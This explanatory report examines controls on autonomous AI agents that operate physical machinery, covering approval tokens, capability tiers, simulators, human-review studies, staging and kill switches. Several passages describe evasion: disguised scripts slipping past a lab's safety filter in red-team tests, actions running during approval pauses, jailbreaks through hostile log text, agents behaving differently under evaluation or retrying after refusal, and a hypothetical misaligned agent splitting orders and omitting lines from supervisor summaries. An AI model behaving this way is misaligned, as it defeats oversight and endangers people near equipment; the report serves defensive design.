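# Controls on irreversible physical actions by autonomous agents

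## How agents act on the physical world, and what makes an action irreversible

An agent is an AI system that chooses and carries out a series of actions towards a goal with little human direction. Most agents act only on software, through actions such as editing files, querying databases and sending messages. Some also control machinery through actuators, which are devices such as motors, valves and heaters that turn a signal into a physical effect. An action is irreversible when nobody can undo its effects at an acceptable cost within the time that matters. A robot arm that has swung left can swing back, but a cutter cannot put back the metal it has removed, and a valve cannot recover gas that has escaped from the building.

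Most controls on agents come from the methods engineers have used to limit dangerous machines since the days of boilers and presses. A guard door that cuts the power when someone opens it works the same way whether a person or a program started the machine. An agent differs from a conventional industrial program, which repeats steps that an engineer wrote and tested in advance. The agent writes new steps for each job, and nobody has tested those particular steps before the machine runs them.

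### What agents control in late 2026

Laboratories have gone furthest in letting agents act on the physical world. In *Agent-authored deposition recipes for X-ray multilayer mirrors* (Penkov, Fu and colleagues, 2026), an agent wrote the programs for a machine that coats glass in layers a few nanometres thick. The agent in *Principles and Techniques for Agentic Research in Experimental Physics* (2026) designs, runs and analyses experiments, passing each approved one to the laboratory's ordinary control program. *The Agentic AI Kerr Lab* (2026) describes agents that operate a microscope by replaying a researcher's recorded mouse and keyboard input, so agents can operate even instruments that have no programming interface.

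Manufacturers are more cautious. The trade publication TechTarget describes industrial agents as coordinators more than controllers, used to route work orders, check stock and suggest a technician. It reports that their use in production remains limited. Sight Machine (2026) sells manufacturers agents that at first analyse and recommend, and customers can later let them control particular settings.

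The best figures on direct control come from a survey by the training body SANS, reported in December in Help Net Security's *AI has ended the assumption that an obscure OT device is a safe one* (2026). (OT, operational technology, means the computers that run physical plant.) Of the organisations that responded, 37% had deployed or were piloting AI for automation, production optimisation or process control. Among the deployments in operation, 26% could write data or commands back to the control system, and respondents were unsure about another 26%, so the true share is roughly between a quarter and a half. The uncertainty arises because the AI platform, the cloud host and the equipment vendor are usually different companies, and none of them documents whether the combination can send commands. The survey counted all kinds of AI, including narrow predictive models, so autonomous agents must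 be a smaller group, of unknown size. Nozomi Networks' *Less than 8% of OT and ICS Companies Have Robust AI Deployment* (2026) reports a vendor-sponsored survey in which only 11.9% of respondents had formally mapped which AI-driven decisions could directly affect physical processes, safety systems or continuity of operation.

Official guidance favours keeping agents at a distance from physical equipment. *Principles for the secure integration of artificial intelligence in operational technology*, by the American and Australian cyber security agencies (CISA and ASD's ACSC) and seven partner bodies, divides a plant into levels, from sensors and actuators at level 0 to business networks at levels 4 and 5. Language models typically sit at the top levels, and the guidance advises that they almost certainly should not make safety decisions. A model that only gives advice can still cause a valve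 to move, because an operator who has accepted forty good recommendations will probably accept the next one. The guidance also warns that people who rely on AI can miss what the AI missed and lose the skill of running the plant by hand.

### From plan to actuator

The coating machine in the mirror experiment shows how an agent acts on the physical world. The job was to deposit 30 identical pairs of ruthenium and carbon layers, each pair 6.85 nm thick, with ruthenium making up 0.215 of the thickness (1.47 nm) and carbon the rest (5.38 nm). Earlier runs had deposited ruthenium at 0.0471 nm per second and carbon at 0.0403 nm per second. At those rates, the shutter must stay open for about 31 seconds for ruthenium and then about 133 seconds for carbon, for each pair. The agent uses such figures to write a recipe, a short program in the machine's own language.

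It then makes a tool call, a structured request that other software carries out. A bridge program offering 17 such tools forwards the recipe to the machine's control application, which checks the capability tier of the agent's access key, the fixed class of commands that the key allows. A read-only key lets the agent inspect the machine but not start it. If the call passes this check, a workstation interprets the recipe and sends short sequences to the motor controllers, because a Windows computer cannot keep time accurately enough to work the shutter itself. The controllers then open the shutter, and material reaches the glass.

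The vacuum is on a separate branch and is run by a programmable logic controller, a small, rugged computer of the kind that runs much factory equipment. The workstation can read the vacuum's state but cannot command it, so even a badly written recipe from the agent cannot reach that equipment.

| Point on the path | In the coating machine | Control that fits there |
|---|---|---|
| Plan | Agent works out layers and times | Limits on the jobs, data and materials the agent gets |
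| Tool call | Agent submits the recipe | Check of access key and values; a person's approval |
| Recipe or schedule | Control application stores and interprets it | Trial on a simulator; cap on quantity |
| Machine controller | Motor controllers time the shutter | Fixed limits on position, speed or temperature |
| Actuator and surroundings | Shutter, power supplies, pumps | Interlocks, a separate safety controller, a plug within reach |

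Controls at the top of this table let a reviewer consider what a command is for, while controls at the bottom apply to everybody. *From Governance Norms to Enforceable Controls* (Koch, 2026) places checks on a running agent at the tool call, where software can still inspect an action before it has outside effects. By the time the same command reaches a motor controller, it is only a number and a duration, and a command that would ruin a mirror looks the same as one that would not. In *Lightfall* (2026), a control platform for the X-ray stations of a particle accelerator, the device controllers and independent safety hardware block unsafe commands from agents and humans alike, and the agent and its tools have no role in protecting people or equipment. *Strategies for Deploying AI Agents in Production at Scientific User Facilities* (2026) likewise advises laboratories in general not to rely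 on the agent to enforce physical limits.

Information also has to travel back up the path to the agent, and the coating machine did not always report whether a command had taken effect. A tool that changes something returns as soon as the control application accepts the request. If an interlock (a device that prevents an action unless some physical condition holds) then blocks the action, the refusal appears only in an event log. Penkov and colleagues found one form of command that the software accepted but discarded without logging, so the caller could reasonably believe a power supply was on while it stayed off. An order to abort returned at once, but the shutdown took about 30 seconds and could stall if a dialog box was waiting for an operator. An agent that takes "accepted" to mean "done" will plan its next step using wrong information about the machine's state.

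### An agent-run workshop

The examples below use a small imaginary workshop run by one agent, which takes orders, schedules the work and writes the machine programs. A brick-lined furnace hardens steel parts in a gas containing ammonia. A milling cell, which is a computer-controlled cutter inside an enclosure with a door, shapes metal blocks. A robot arm carries parts between the two. It can also assemble more arms like itself from milled parts and purchased motors and circuit boards, so it is a simple case of a machine that can copy itself. People come in to load stock and clear jams.

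To harden a batch, the agent writes a heating program and submits it by a tool call. Scheduling software queues the program, a temperature controller follows it, and the heating elements warm the bricks. The coating machine's commands follow the same path, but more can go wrong at the last step when the agent is heating bricks.

### Degrees of irreversibility

Earlier planning research treated reversibility as a yes-or-no property. *Cost-Sensitive Reversibility of Non-Deterministic Actions* (Canonaco, Pozanco and Borrajo, 2026) defines it relative to a budget. Suppose a recovery plan *P* is guaranteed to eventually restore the state that existed before an action *a*. Let *wrc(P, a)* be the highest total cost *P* could incur, across every state in which an agent might take the action and every outcome the action might have. The action is strongly reversible within budget *k* if some such plan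 satisfies *wrc(P, a)* ≤ *k*. A weaker definition counts only the cheapest successful route back from each outcome, which may depend on luck.

Canonaco and colleagues give the example of a shopping agent. Putting an item in the basket costs 1 to undo. Once the order is placed, the agent can cancel, search again and refill the basket for 3 if the goods have not shipped. If they have shipped, the return alone costs 10 and the total is 12. The item may also sell out while the agent is trying to put it back in the basket, and the agent may then have to repeat the process any number of times. The total can therefore exceed 12 and has no guaranteed upper limit. Canonaco and colleagues suggest that an agent should turn to a human when it has no acceptable guaranteed bound. For machinery, the budget also needs to include time, since a repair that costs little may still take six weeks.

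In the workshop, the easiest accident to undo is a deleted or overwritten file. If the agent overwrites a milling program, someone can restore the backup in a minute, provided that the three conditions set out in *Can You Undo It?* (Waghmare and Sufi, 2026) hold: a full record of the earlier state exists, the person or program doing the repair already has authority to write it back, and no outsider has seen, received or acted on the change. Even then, if a colleague edited the file after the agent did, restoring the old copy erases the colleague's work.

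A scrapped part fails the first condition because a steel block has no backup. If the mill cuts a slot in the wrong place, the workshop can't restore the part and has to replace it, which takes another block and another hour. Replacing bar stock is cheap, but a special casting is very expensive and takes a long time to arrive. The coating experiment also produced a scrapped part. Using the calibration data as supplied, the agent made a mirror that missed its target period by 20%. A recipe like that can pass every machine check because the checks don't model how layers grow. At the shutter times above, depositing thirty pairs takes about 80 minutes. That loss was acceptable, and two rounds of measurement and correction reduced the error to 0.79%.

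A workshop can pay to restore a damaged furnace lining completely, but it loses the time the repair takes. The brick can crack if it heats or cools too fast, and one wrong number in a heating program may cause this. To repair the lining, a crew has to let the furnace cool, break out the old brick, lay new brick and dry it slowly. Every order that needs hardening waits until the furnace is running again.

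If ammonia escapes, the supplier will refill the cylinder for a modest sum, but nobody can recover the gas that has drifted out of the door or undo the exposure of anyone who breathed it. An injury is at the far end of the scale, because surgery and damages may help but can't return the person to their state before the accident. *Revisable by Design* (2026) divides agents' actions along similar lines: those with nothing to undo, those with an exact inverse, those that someone can only compensate for at some loss, and those with no remedy. Once the agent has acted, it can't eliminate that loss, however capable it is. Designers can reduce it beforehand by building tools that have an undo or by putting the irreversible steps last.

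Survey data suggest that physical recovery is slow. *CISOs say OT will survive a cyberattack* (Help Net Security, 2026) reports that 27% of respondents to another SANS survey estimated they could bring their most critical facility back online within a day. In the previous year's survey, the SANS Institute found that nearly one in five security incidents took more than a month to fix, largely because staff must check the state of each device and the process before restarting a plant. A plant that an agent has disrupted by mistake would need much the same checks.

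An action can also become harder to reverse while it is under way. An order is easy to cancel until it ships. A bad heating program is harmless while the brick's temperature is changing at a safe rate, but a control that would have worked in those minutes is useless afterwards. An abort that takes 30 seconds is fast enough for a furnace that takes an hour to overheat, but too slow for an arm swinging towards somebody's head.

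### Error, misuse and the agent's own aims

Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) classifies harms from AI partly by who the adversary is. Mistakes involve no adversary. In misuse, the adversary is a person directing the system, and in misalignment it is the AI system itself, which takes actions it knows its developer did not intend. Any of the three could cause the same physical damage, such as a cracked lining.

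The familiar case is error, as when the agent in the workshop confuses Celsius with Fahrenheit or works from an outdated temperature reading. *Big Brains, Tiny Board* (2026), which describes an agent-run instrument for watching fruit flies develop, notes that agents driving instruments have departed from their instructions, and counts a person who can reach the instrument and unplug it among its main safeguards. Ordinary safety engineering works well against errors because an agent that makes a mistake isn't trying to get past the checks.

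Agents can also cause physical harm through deliberate misuse. Perlo, Robey and colleagues (2025) point out in *Embodied AI* that robots built on language models inherit their weakness to jailbreaks (prompts that defeat a model's refusals), and that an attacker could use one to make a robot run into people. The attacker need not talk to the agent directly, since hostile text in a log file or error message may be enough if the agent reads it. Attackers also target staff. One in five respondents in the December survey had encountered deepfake-assisted deception aimed at site staff, and plants often approve changes by telephone because someone recognises the caller's voice.

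An agent with aims of its own is the hardest case, and controls that are adequate for accidental errors may fail against it. Suppose a range check and a supervisor each miss one wrong furnace command in a hundred. If their misses are independent, one wrong command in ten thousand gets past both. This calculation doesn't apply to an agent that looks for commands that pass both checks and issues only those. If such an agent wanted more arms than its operators did, it could split one large order into many small ones, keep every value within range, and write the supervisor a summary that omits the important line.

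Experiments on real equipment have so far mostly dealt with error rather than deliberate harm. Penkov and colleagues state that nobody has deliberately tried to break their safety layer. The main design in *A hardware-safety-gated system for LLM-written native ARTIQ control code* (2026) puts a filter between an agent and a trapped-ion experiment. It assumes that the agent may make mistakes or read hostile text but intends no harm, though a separate test drops that assumption.

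Addressing one cause can also make another worse. *Misalignment or misuse?* (2025) observes that outsiders can repurpose a system that people can easily correct. If the workshop's agent does whatever the person at the console tells it, the owner can stop it from building unwanted arms, but anyone who steals the owner's password can make it build them.

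## Approving individual commands before they reach the machine

One way to limit an agent is to check each command before the machine runs it. Software or a person can approve the command, and many systems use both. The check only works if the machine rejects every command that has not passed. Two laboratories have described in detail how they enforce this. One uses authorisation tokens, each of which records the approval of a particular command, and the machine does not execute a command without its token. The other relies on the capability tier of the agent's access key and on the machine's own interlocks.

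### Tokens in the trapped-ion laboratory

*A hardware-safety-gated system for LLM-written native ARTIQ control code* describes a system that Duanyang Wang and colleagues run at Duke University and have also tested at the University of Maryland. The Duke experiment holds a calcium ion and a charged molecule in an electric trap and manipulates them with lasers. An agent based on Claude Opus 4.8 writes the control scripts from scratch but has no direct connection to the equipment. Every call goes first to the safety filter, a program that forwards it only if a valid token exists for that call.

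A token covers one call with exactly the contents the filter checked, and it expires when the call runs. The agent therefore can't use it twice, attach it to a different call or use it for two calls at once. In the imaginary workshop, a token for a program that heats the furnace at 50 degrees an hour would not work if the rate were changed to 500.

Most tokens come from an automatic review:

1. The filter reads the script's code and compares the functions it calls and the libraries it imports with a list of forbidden ones, such as those that would let a script take over the computer it runs on.
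2. A simulator on a separate computer runs the script. Software models stand in for the real devices, and the simulator records every operation the script would have performed.
3. The filter compares each frequency, voltage and pulse in that record with limits that the operator has set for the device concerned.
4. If every operation is within its limits, the filter issues a token and the script goes to the hardware. If any value is too high or too low, the filter blocks the call.

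The filter also blocks a call when it can't complete its check, for instance because the script uses a device with no stated limits or because the simulator is offline. The call then goes to a person, who can add the device and its limits to the configuration or issue a token by hand.

People also issue the tokens for operations that could do irreversible damage, such as switching off the trap's radio-frequency field, which loses every ion and forces the laboratory to reload the trap. A token from a person may be valid for a set number of uses, and it lasts from one session to the next until someone revokes it. Reusing a token saves work, but an operator who allows twenty uses reviews the command only once, and the machine may be in a different state each time the command runs. Instruments that the simulator doesn't model, such as the waveform generator that drives a magnetic coil, work only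 with tokens from a person.

The agent cannot operate the most hazardous equipment. The filter rejects any script that contains a command to the valve that lets oxygen into the vacuum chamber. The oven that supplies atoms to the trap runs from a separate power supply on its own cable, and none of the agent's tools connect to it.

### Capability tiers in the coating laboratory

The coating machine described earlier uses standing permissions. Penkov and colleagues gave their agent an access key with one of three capability tiers, and the control application accepts any command within the key's tier without separate approval. A Read key gives access to 12 tools for inspecting the machine. A Recipe key adds four more, which validate, upload, start and abort recipes. A Manual key also adds a tool that sends commands straight to a device. The laboratory can cap the tier for the whole installation,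 so that a Manual key works only as a Recipe key.

The agent held a Recipe key. When something went wrong, it couldn't switch on a power supply to see what happened, so it wrote short test recipes to find the fault. The control application applies the machine's interlocks on the same path for commands from the agent and the operator's panel, so an interlock that stops a person's command also stops the same command from the agent.

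Tiers are simpler to run than tokens because nobody has to build a simulator or set the agent's limits for each device. But a Recipe key lets bad recipes run as well as good ones. The recipe that produced the 20% error passed validation with no faults found, although the laboratory accepted an error of at most 3%. Carbon was building up about 30% faster than the laboratory's records implied. Once the agent had the measurements, its first correction reduced the error to 2.26%, and the final error was 0.79%.

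A careful human reviewer would probably have approved the bad recipe too, because its shutter times were within half a second of those in a recipe that had made a good mirror on the same machine a few months earlier. The machine had changed since then, and only measuring the finished mirror revealed this.

The checks could not detect other mistakes either. One run deposited a complete set of layers on an empty holder because the operator had forgotten the glass and the machine has no sensor for it. Before the mirror runs, Penkov found that the configuration file had the argon and nitrogen valves swapped. A command to open the argon valve would have passed every check and let in nitrogen.

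The interface itself was unreliable. Besides the command that the software accepted and silently discarded, Penkov and colleagues describe connections that drop halfway through a command. The agent then can't tell whether the command ran, and resending it might toggle a valve twice, so the software repeats only read requests. In one failed run, the power supplies were delivering no voltage, but the agent was getting an old reading and couldn't see that there was no plasma. Alarms also stay on the list until an operator resets them, even if the cause has gone. A person who relies on outdated information like this may approve a command that is wrong for the machine's current state.

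Penkov and colleagues recommend reading the machine's state back after every command. They list 16 defects, none of which they attribute to the agent. Penkov owns the company that sells the control software, so attributing defects to that software goes against his own interest.

### What the automatic checks miss

The trapped-ion simulator runs each script only once, and its simulated light detector always reports zero. It therefore runs the steps for a zero reading and skips those for any other reading. Similarly, a furnace program might raise the power only if the bricks are below 400°C. If the simulated bricks are always at 600°C, the simulation never tests the step that raises the power.

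Simulating every possibility soon becomes impractical. A script with *n* yes-or-no measurements has up to 2ⁿ paths, or more than a million for twenty measurements. If a loop repeats until a measurement comes out right, the number of paths has no fixed limit. The filter therefore rejects scripts in which it recognises that hardware steps depend on measurements, and the agent mostly writes scripts whose hardware steps are fixed in advance. Such scripts were enough for calibrating the trap, but not for work in which the machine must react to measurements within a fraction of a second.

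Approvals can also go out of date. To save time, the filter stores a fingerprint of each script that has passed and skips the simulation if the agent submits the same script again. If the operator later tightens a limit, the stored approval remains valid until the operator removes it by hand. For example, if the workshop's owner lowers the furnace's maximum heating rate after finding a crack in the lining, a program approved last month could still run at the old rate. Wang and colleagues decided that simulating every stored script again after each change of limits would take too long during routine tuning. *Strategies for Deploying AI Agents in Production at Scientific User Facilities*, written largely by staff of the Advanced Photon Source, an X-ray facility in Illinois, recommends that each approval state its target, the change it allows and the conditions under which it is valid, and that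 the system check these again just before execution.

The filter can enforce only the limits that somebody wrote down. Several channels may feed the same laser beam, each within its own limit, while their combined power is too high. The operator has to anticipate this and set a limit on the total. Neither laboratory's system checks whether an experiment is sensible, so a script can stay within every limit and still measure nothing of interest.

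Wang and colleagues attacked their own filter to find where its protection ended. On the live control hardware at Maryland, with no ions in the loop, they submitted 1,932 scripts and ran about 250 further tests on the filter's internal interfaces. The filter rejected every openly stated operation that exceeded a limit, including values that built up gradually over repeated loops. The researchers could not reuse a token, move it to another tool or forge the log. The campaign also included 631 realistic calibration scripts to check that the filter did not simply reject everything, and the filter approved all of them.

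Some deliberately disguised scripts got through. No list of forbidden operations can be complete, because a general-purpose programming language offers too many ways to express them. The simulator also doesn't reproduce every feature of the real devices, and one route for running files bypassed the review. Wang and colleagues plan to close that route and replace the list of forbidden constructs with a list of permitted ones, so that unfamiliar code fails the check. This will probably reject some legitimate scripts, though perhaps not many, since the ordinary calibration scripts were structurally different from the ones that evaded the filter. The current filter works well against an agent's mistakes but less well against deliberate evasion.

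### Actions that run despite a rejection

A check can't stop commands that reach the machine some other way. The Advanced Photon Source guidance suggests a gateway in front of the control system, with read-only access unless a job needs more, and a lock that lets only one person or program move an instrument at a time.

The same guidance describes a tool server, BAIT MCP, that moves equipment as soon as it receives a command. Its designers left out an approval step so that each facility could set its approval policy in one place, the software that runs the agent. If that software has no approval step either, no human reviews the commands. The server does queue commands and run them one at a time, so the agent can't move a motor in the middle of a scan.

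Most agent software offers an approval step, but it may block fewer actions than people expect. In *Stop Means Stop*, Khan (2026) tested six agent frameworks, the programs that pass an agent's decisions to its tools. The basic tests used small scripted workflows with no AI model, so any failure had to come from the framework. Each workflow paused for a person's decision while a log recorded when actions took effect. Five of the frameworks can ask for approval before an action: LangGraph, its JavaScript version, LlamaIndex Workflows, Microsoft Agent Framework and the OpenAI Agents SDK. In all five, the pause stopped only the branch requesting approval. An action on a parallel branch of the same step went ahead, and rejecting the request afterwards couldn't undo it. The sixth, CrewAI, asks for a person's comments only after a tool has run.

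In the workshop, the agent might ask the supervisor to approve a furnace job and, in the same step, open the ammonia valve to have the gas ready. The supervisor sees that the job is paused and takes ten minutes to reject it, while the gas flows the whole time.

Khan then had four models plan each of three tasks 100 times and ran the plans through LangGraph. In 215 of the 1,200 runs, a consequential action took effect during the approval pause. GPT-4o accounted for 133 of these runs, Llama 3.3 for 56 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 for 26. The action ran every time a model produced the kind of plan that causes the problem, but DeepSeek's model never produced one.

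These results come from a test program that put the consequential action beside the approval request instead of after it. When Khan ran 1,000 randomly generated workflows, all 363 actions that came after an approval request waited for the decision, while all 577 that ran alongside one in the same step took effect. A developer who makes the action depend on the approval is therefore protected, at least in LangGraph. The three tasks were also likely to trigger the fault, and the models are no longer current. On a set of customer-service tasks written by other researchers, models usually took consequential actions one at a time, and Khan describes the gap as latent. But that tendency isn't a safeguard, because when GPT-4o was given five jobs that each needed two consequential actions, it requested both at once in all 500 runs.

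Khan also found that in both versions of LangGraph, an action placed just before the approval request in the same step ran again when the person approved. This repetition is more serious for physical actions than for database entries, because a milling cell that repeats a cut may ruin the part.

Khan's fix is to make every action get a release from a separate program, SoundGate. It holds an action that needs approval until someone decides, and keeps refusing a rejected action if the agent submits it again. It releases each action only once and refuses anything further from a cancelled run. With SoundGate in place, no action got through during the pause in any of the 1,200 runs.

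This works only if every action goes through the gate. If a developer forgets to connect a tool, it keeps working without approval and nobody notices. Khan therefore also set up the operating system so that tools could reach only the gate over the network. A forgotten tool then fails with an error the first time anyone uses it. Laboratory equipment often has other connections, such as the cable to the trapped-ion oven, and those would need their own restrictions.

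### How carefully people review commands

When every command needs approval, the decision rests with a person who may not be paying attention. Most of the evidence comes from software agents. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that users of Claude Code, the company's programming agent, accepted 93% of its permission requests. The later *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) gives a figure of 97%. Most requests are for harmless commands, so a high acceptance rate doesn't prove that people aren't reading them. But users rejected 39% of the agent's plans, which suggests that they examine a plan more carefully than a single command.

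To measure attention, Anthropic had a research company recruit 1,053 paid testers and replace one request in each session with a plainly dangerous command. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests. An automatic classifier, which Anthropic was arguing people should adopt, blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89%. The testers were in a test environment and had nothing of their own at stake, so an engineer standing next to a real furnace would probably do better. Low stakes are a weaker explanation for the decline over a session, because the stakes were the same throughout.

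By the same figures, the testers would have added little to the classifier. It missed 116 commands, and the testers caught six of them. If the two had made their mistakes independently, the testers would have caught about 16. The commands the classifier misses are apparently also harder for people to catch, so having a person review what the classifier allows gives less protection than multiplying their error rates would suggest. In Anthropic's earlier test, the classifier missed 17% of 52 real cases in which the agent had gone beyond what the user wanted. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes themselves.

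People also approve commands because the requests tell them too little. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents damaging files and found that user review had contributed to 105. In 80 of them the user had approved actions automatically, in 31 the request showed the command but not what it would do to the files, and some reports had both problems. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, warns that repeated approval may come from fatigue or a deadline rather than growing trust. An agent may also respond to a refusal by trying another approach. One person interviewed for the study had this happen after refusing several requests, and couldn't tell whether the agent was still respecting the refusal.

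Better information helps people judge an agent's requests. Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026), in *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, asked 80 volunteers to approve or refuse requests, half of which were unsafe. In one example, a user wants an agent to send an auditor only the totals from some invoices. The agent copies the full invoices into a file and then asks to send that file to the auditor. The recipient and the tool are both permitted, so only the file's history shows that the request is unsafe. Each volunteer saw one of four kinds of request.

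| What the request showed | Unsafe requests approved | Legitimate requests approved | Median time to decide |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 s |
| The exact details of the action | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 s |
| Those details, the user's instructions and a full log | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 s |
| The same facts, with their combined effect stated | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 s |

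Most of the improvement came from showing more facts. Stating their combined effect also seems to have helped, but after adjustment the difference between the last two rows could be due to chance. Even the best version let through nearly a quarter of the unsafe requests. Half of all requests in the study were unsafe, whereas in a workshop where almost every request is legitimate, the supervisor has less reason to look for unsafe ones.

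The workshop's supervisor could easily face the same kind of problem as the auditor. A request to mill eight brackets looks harmless unless the supervisor knows the agent has already made or bought everything else it needs for another robot arm.

The agent also shouldn't write the description that the supervisor reads, because it might leave out the important line. Hossain and colleagues took their description from a monitor that records what the agent does. Anthropic's classifier likewise doesn't see the agent's messages, so the agent can't argue for an approval.

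### Keeping approval for irreversible steps

The usual response to these problems is to ask people only about the steps that matter. *A Two-Dimensional Framework for AI Agent Design Patterns* (2026) describes a sequence in which software blocks forbidden actions, approves low-risk ones and sends the rest to a person, sorting actions by how reversible they are and how much damage they could do. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) calls reversibility the most important factor in deciding how far to automate an action, because a mistake that someone can undo is only a setback. Both the trapped-ion laboratory and the Advanced Photon Source guidance would have people confirm the irreversible steps.

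Reviewing only the irreversible commands saves a lot of time. Suppose the workshop's agent issues 400 commands a day and a supervisor needs 33 seconds to review each, the median for the best version in the study by Hossain and colleagues. Reviewing them all would take nearly four hours. If only five are irreversible, the supervisor can spend three minutes on each of those and finish in 15 minutes.

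It is less certain whether people then make better decisions. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) had 113 people without software backgrounds supervise an agent through a simulated day of 18 actions, seven of which went beyond what the user had asked for. When people approved every action separately, about 40% of those seven went through. Another group first set standing rules for spending, sending, deleting and reading private data. They saw about 11 requests instead of 18, but about 60% of the seven went through.

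The rules failed mainly because people avoided deciding in advance. They could choose "allow", "ask" or "never", and they chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules. Most of the excess actions therefore came back to them as requests, and of the 148 that went through, 133 had a person's approval. Yan's rules covered types of action, not reversibility, so the study doesn't test the proposal directly, but it does show that reducing the number of requests is not enough to make people refuse the bad ones. *Let the Agent Do It?* suggests showing in the request whether the user could recover from the action, which would at least help the supervisor see which requests deserve the three minutes.

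Somebody also has to decide in advance which commands are irreversible. If the workshop's owner lists the ammonia valve but forgets that fast cooling can crack the furnace lining, the agent can crack it without approval. Some actions happen too quickly for a person to approve. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* points out that when the time available is shorter than a competent person needs for review, the choice is between automating the action under other controls and not automating it at all. A supervisor cannot approve each movement of a robot arm that changes direction several times a second, so they have to approve the job as a whole, and something faster than a person has to be able to stop the arm.

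An owner can test whether reviewers actually check the commands that still need approval. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (2026) recommends recording how long reviewers take and how often they refuse or edit a proposal, and planting wrong proposals that the system stops before they take effect. If the supervisor takes two seconds to approve a planted program that would heat the furnace at 500 degrees an hour, the agent is in practice running the furnace without supervision.

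## Staging, stopping and undoing physical work

A supervisor who approves a bad furnace program can still avoid most of the damage if the program runs first on a simulator and then in an empty furnace. Engineers stage hazardous work this way so that irreversible steps are few, come late, and each need a separate release. Staging gives people more chances to stop the work, but stopping a furnace doesn't reverse the changes it has already made.

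### One furnace job in stages

Suppose a customer wants the imaginary workshop to harden 200 steel shafts. The furnace has to heat them to 520°C and hold them there in ammonia for 30 hours. The ammonia breaks down on the hot steel into hydrogen and nitrogen, and some of the nitrogen soaks into the surface and hardens it. The agent writes the program, and the workshop runs it in stages.

| Stage | What happens | What a mistake could cost | What is still recoverable |
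|---|---|---|---|
| Emulation | A software model of the furnace runs the program | A few minutes | Everything |
| Run without material | The empty furnace heats up, filled with nitrogen | A day's work, perhaps the lining | All the shafts |
| Trial batch | Five offcuts of the same steel go through the whole program | The offcuts, or a gas leak | All the shafts |
| Hold point | The furnace stands cold while someone measures the offcuts | Waiting time | All the shafts |
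| Full production | The 200 shafts go in | The whole order, or a gas leak | All the shafts until the ammonia valve opens, and few afterwards |

The emulation would catch a program that heats at 500 degrees an hour instead of 50, but not swapped gas valves like those Penkov found on the coating machine, because the model's valves are connected correctly. The run without material can reveal a swapped valve if someone checks which gas arrives. But an empty furnace heats faster than a full one, and its bricks can crack just as easily, so this run should wait until the program has passed the emulation.

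A single offcut is enough to reveal a wrong temperature, because the error affects every piece. Other faults affect only a fraction *p* of the pieces, such as those near a draughty door. If the pieces are placed at random, a trial of *n* pieces has a 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ chance of including a bad one. With five pieces and a fault that affects one in ten, the chance is only 41%. A small batch also does not reduce the danger from the gas, since a leak is as harmful with five pieces in the furnace as with 200. The workshop therefore needs another hold point before the trial for a leak test.

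A hold point only works where the process can wait. The shafts would keep hardening if the furnace waited at 520°C in ammonia, but a cold furnace full of nitrogen can stand for a week. The furnace's own controller should enforce the wait by requiring a release signal, because an agent could lose an instruction to wait for the supervisor. Graham Turner's *NCSC Publishes Interim Guidance on Agentic AI Security* reports a warning from the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) that an agent on a long task may lose important constraints when software compresses its working memory. The NCSC published its interim advice on agents on 20 August 2026 and is preparing formal guidance to replace it, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Urges Stronger Controls for Agentic AI Systems*.

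The release should cover the exact program that passed the trial. The Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), which six agencies from five countries wrote together, warns that agents may behave differently under evaluation. If the agent could write a new program after the trial, the five good offcuts would be very weak evidence that the 200 shafts would come out right.

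The same ordering applies within the production run. The workshop loads the shafts, replaces the air with nitrogen, heats the furnace, and only then opens the ammonia valve. Until then, it can still cool the furnace and take out usable shafts. Afterwards, a second run can usually thicken a hard layer that is too thin, but nobody can make a thick one thinner, so an agent unsure how long to run the process should choose the shorter time.

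The NCSC also suggests running early experiments during office hours, when more people are watching. A 40-hour job won't fit within office hours, but the workshop can choose which part of it falls within them. Heating by 500 degrees at 50 degrees an hour takes ten hours, so a run that starts at ten in the evening reaches the ammonia step at eight in the morning.

### Why stopping is not undoing

If someone notices a wrong temperature 12 hours after the ammonia valve opened and presses stop, the heaters turn off, but the steel keeps the nitrogen it has absorbed, the bricks are still at several hundred degrees, and the chamber is still full of ammonia and hydrogen. An opinion article in Gulf News says that, similarly, stopping an agent may not cancel a payment instruction it has already sent to another system. Staff then have to find out whether the payment is pending or complete before they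 restart anything.

Stopping the agent is a separate job from stopping the furnace. The NCSC advises that an operator should "always be able to 'pull the plug'" on an agent immediately. Ending the agent's own process may not be enough, so the advice includes controls that restrict network access and cut the connection between the agent and the computers running its model. Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* (2026) explains that powerful AI systems run across many computers, so they can't be shut down at a single point.

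These measures stop new commands, but the temperature controller will keep running the program it already has, whether or not that program is sound. The furnace therefore needs its own stop that works without the agent or the network. The workshop also has to keep the operator's panel and the gas alarms off the network it plans to cut, or it won't be able to monitor the furnace after the cut.

Response times suited to software can be far too slow for machinery. According to Gulf News, when OpenAI's monitoring raises an alert of the highest severity, the activity must be paused unless responders establish that the alert is false within 30 minutes of being paged. A furnace heating at 500 degrees an hour would get 250 degrees hotter in that time.

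After the stop, people or software may have to take compensating actions, which offset an effect that they can't reverse exactly. A refund a week later, for example, compensates for a payment, but the customer has still gone without the money for that week. Hector Garcia-Molina and Kenneth Salem set out a standard database method for compensating actions in *Sagas* (1987). Each step *Tᵢ* of a long job has a compensating step *Cᵢ*. If the job fails after step *j*, the system runs the compensating steps in reverse order, from *Cⱼ* to *C₁*.

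In the furnace, the compensating steps are to flush out the ammonia and hydrogen, cool the bricks slowly and unload the shafts. They must happen in that order, because opening the door first would let air mix with the hydrogen, which can explode. Flushing a two-cubic-metre furnace with ten cubic metres of nitrogen an hour takes 12 minutes per chamber volume. If the nitrogen mixes evenly with the gas in the chamber, the fraction of the old gas left after *n* volumes is e⁻ⁿ, so 0.7% remains after five volumes, or an hour.

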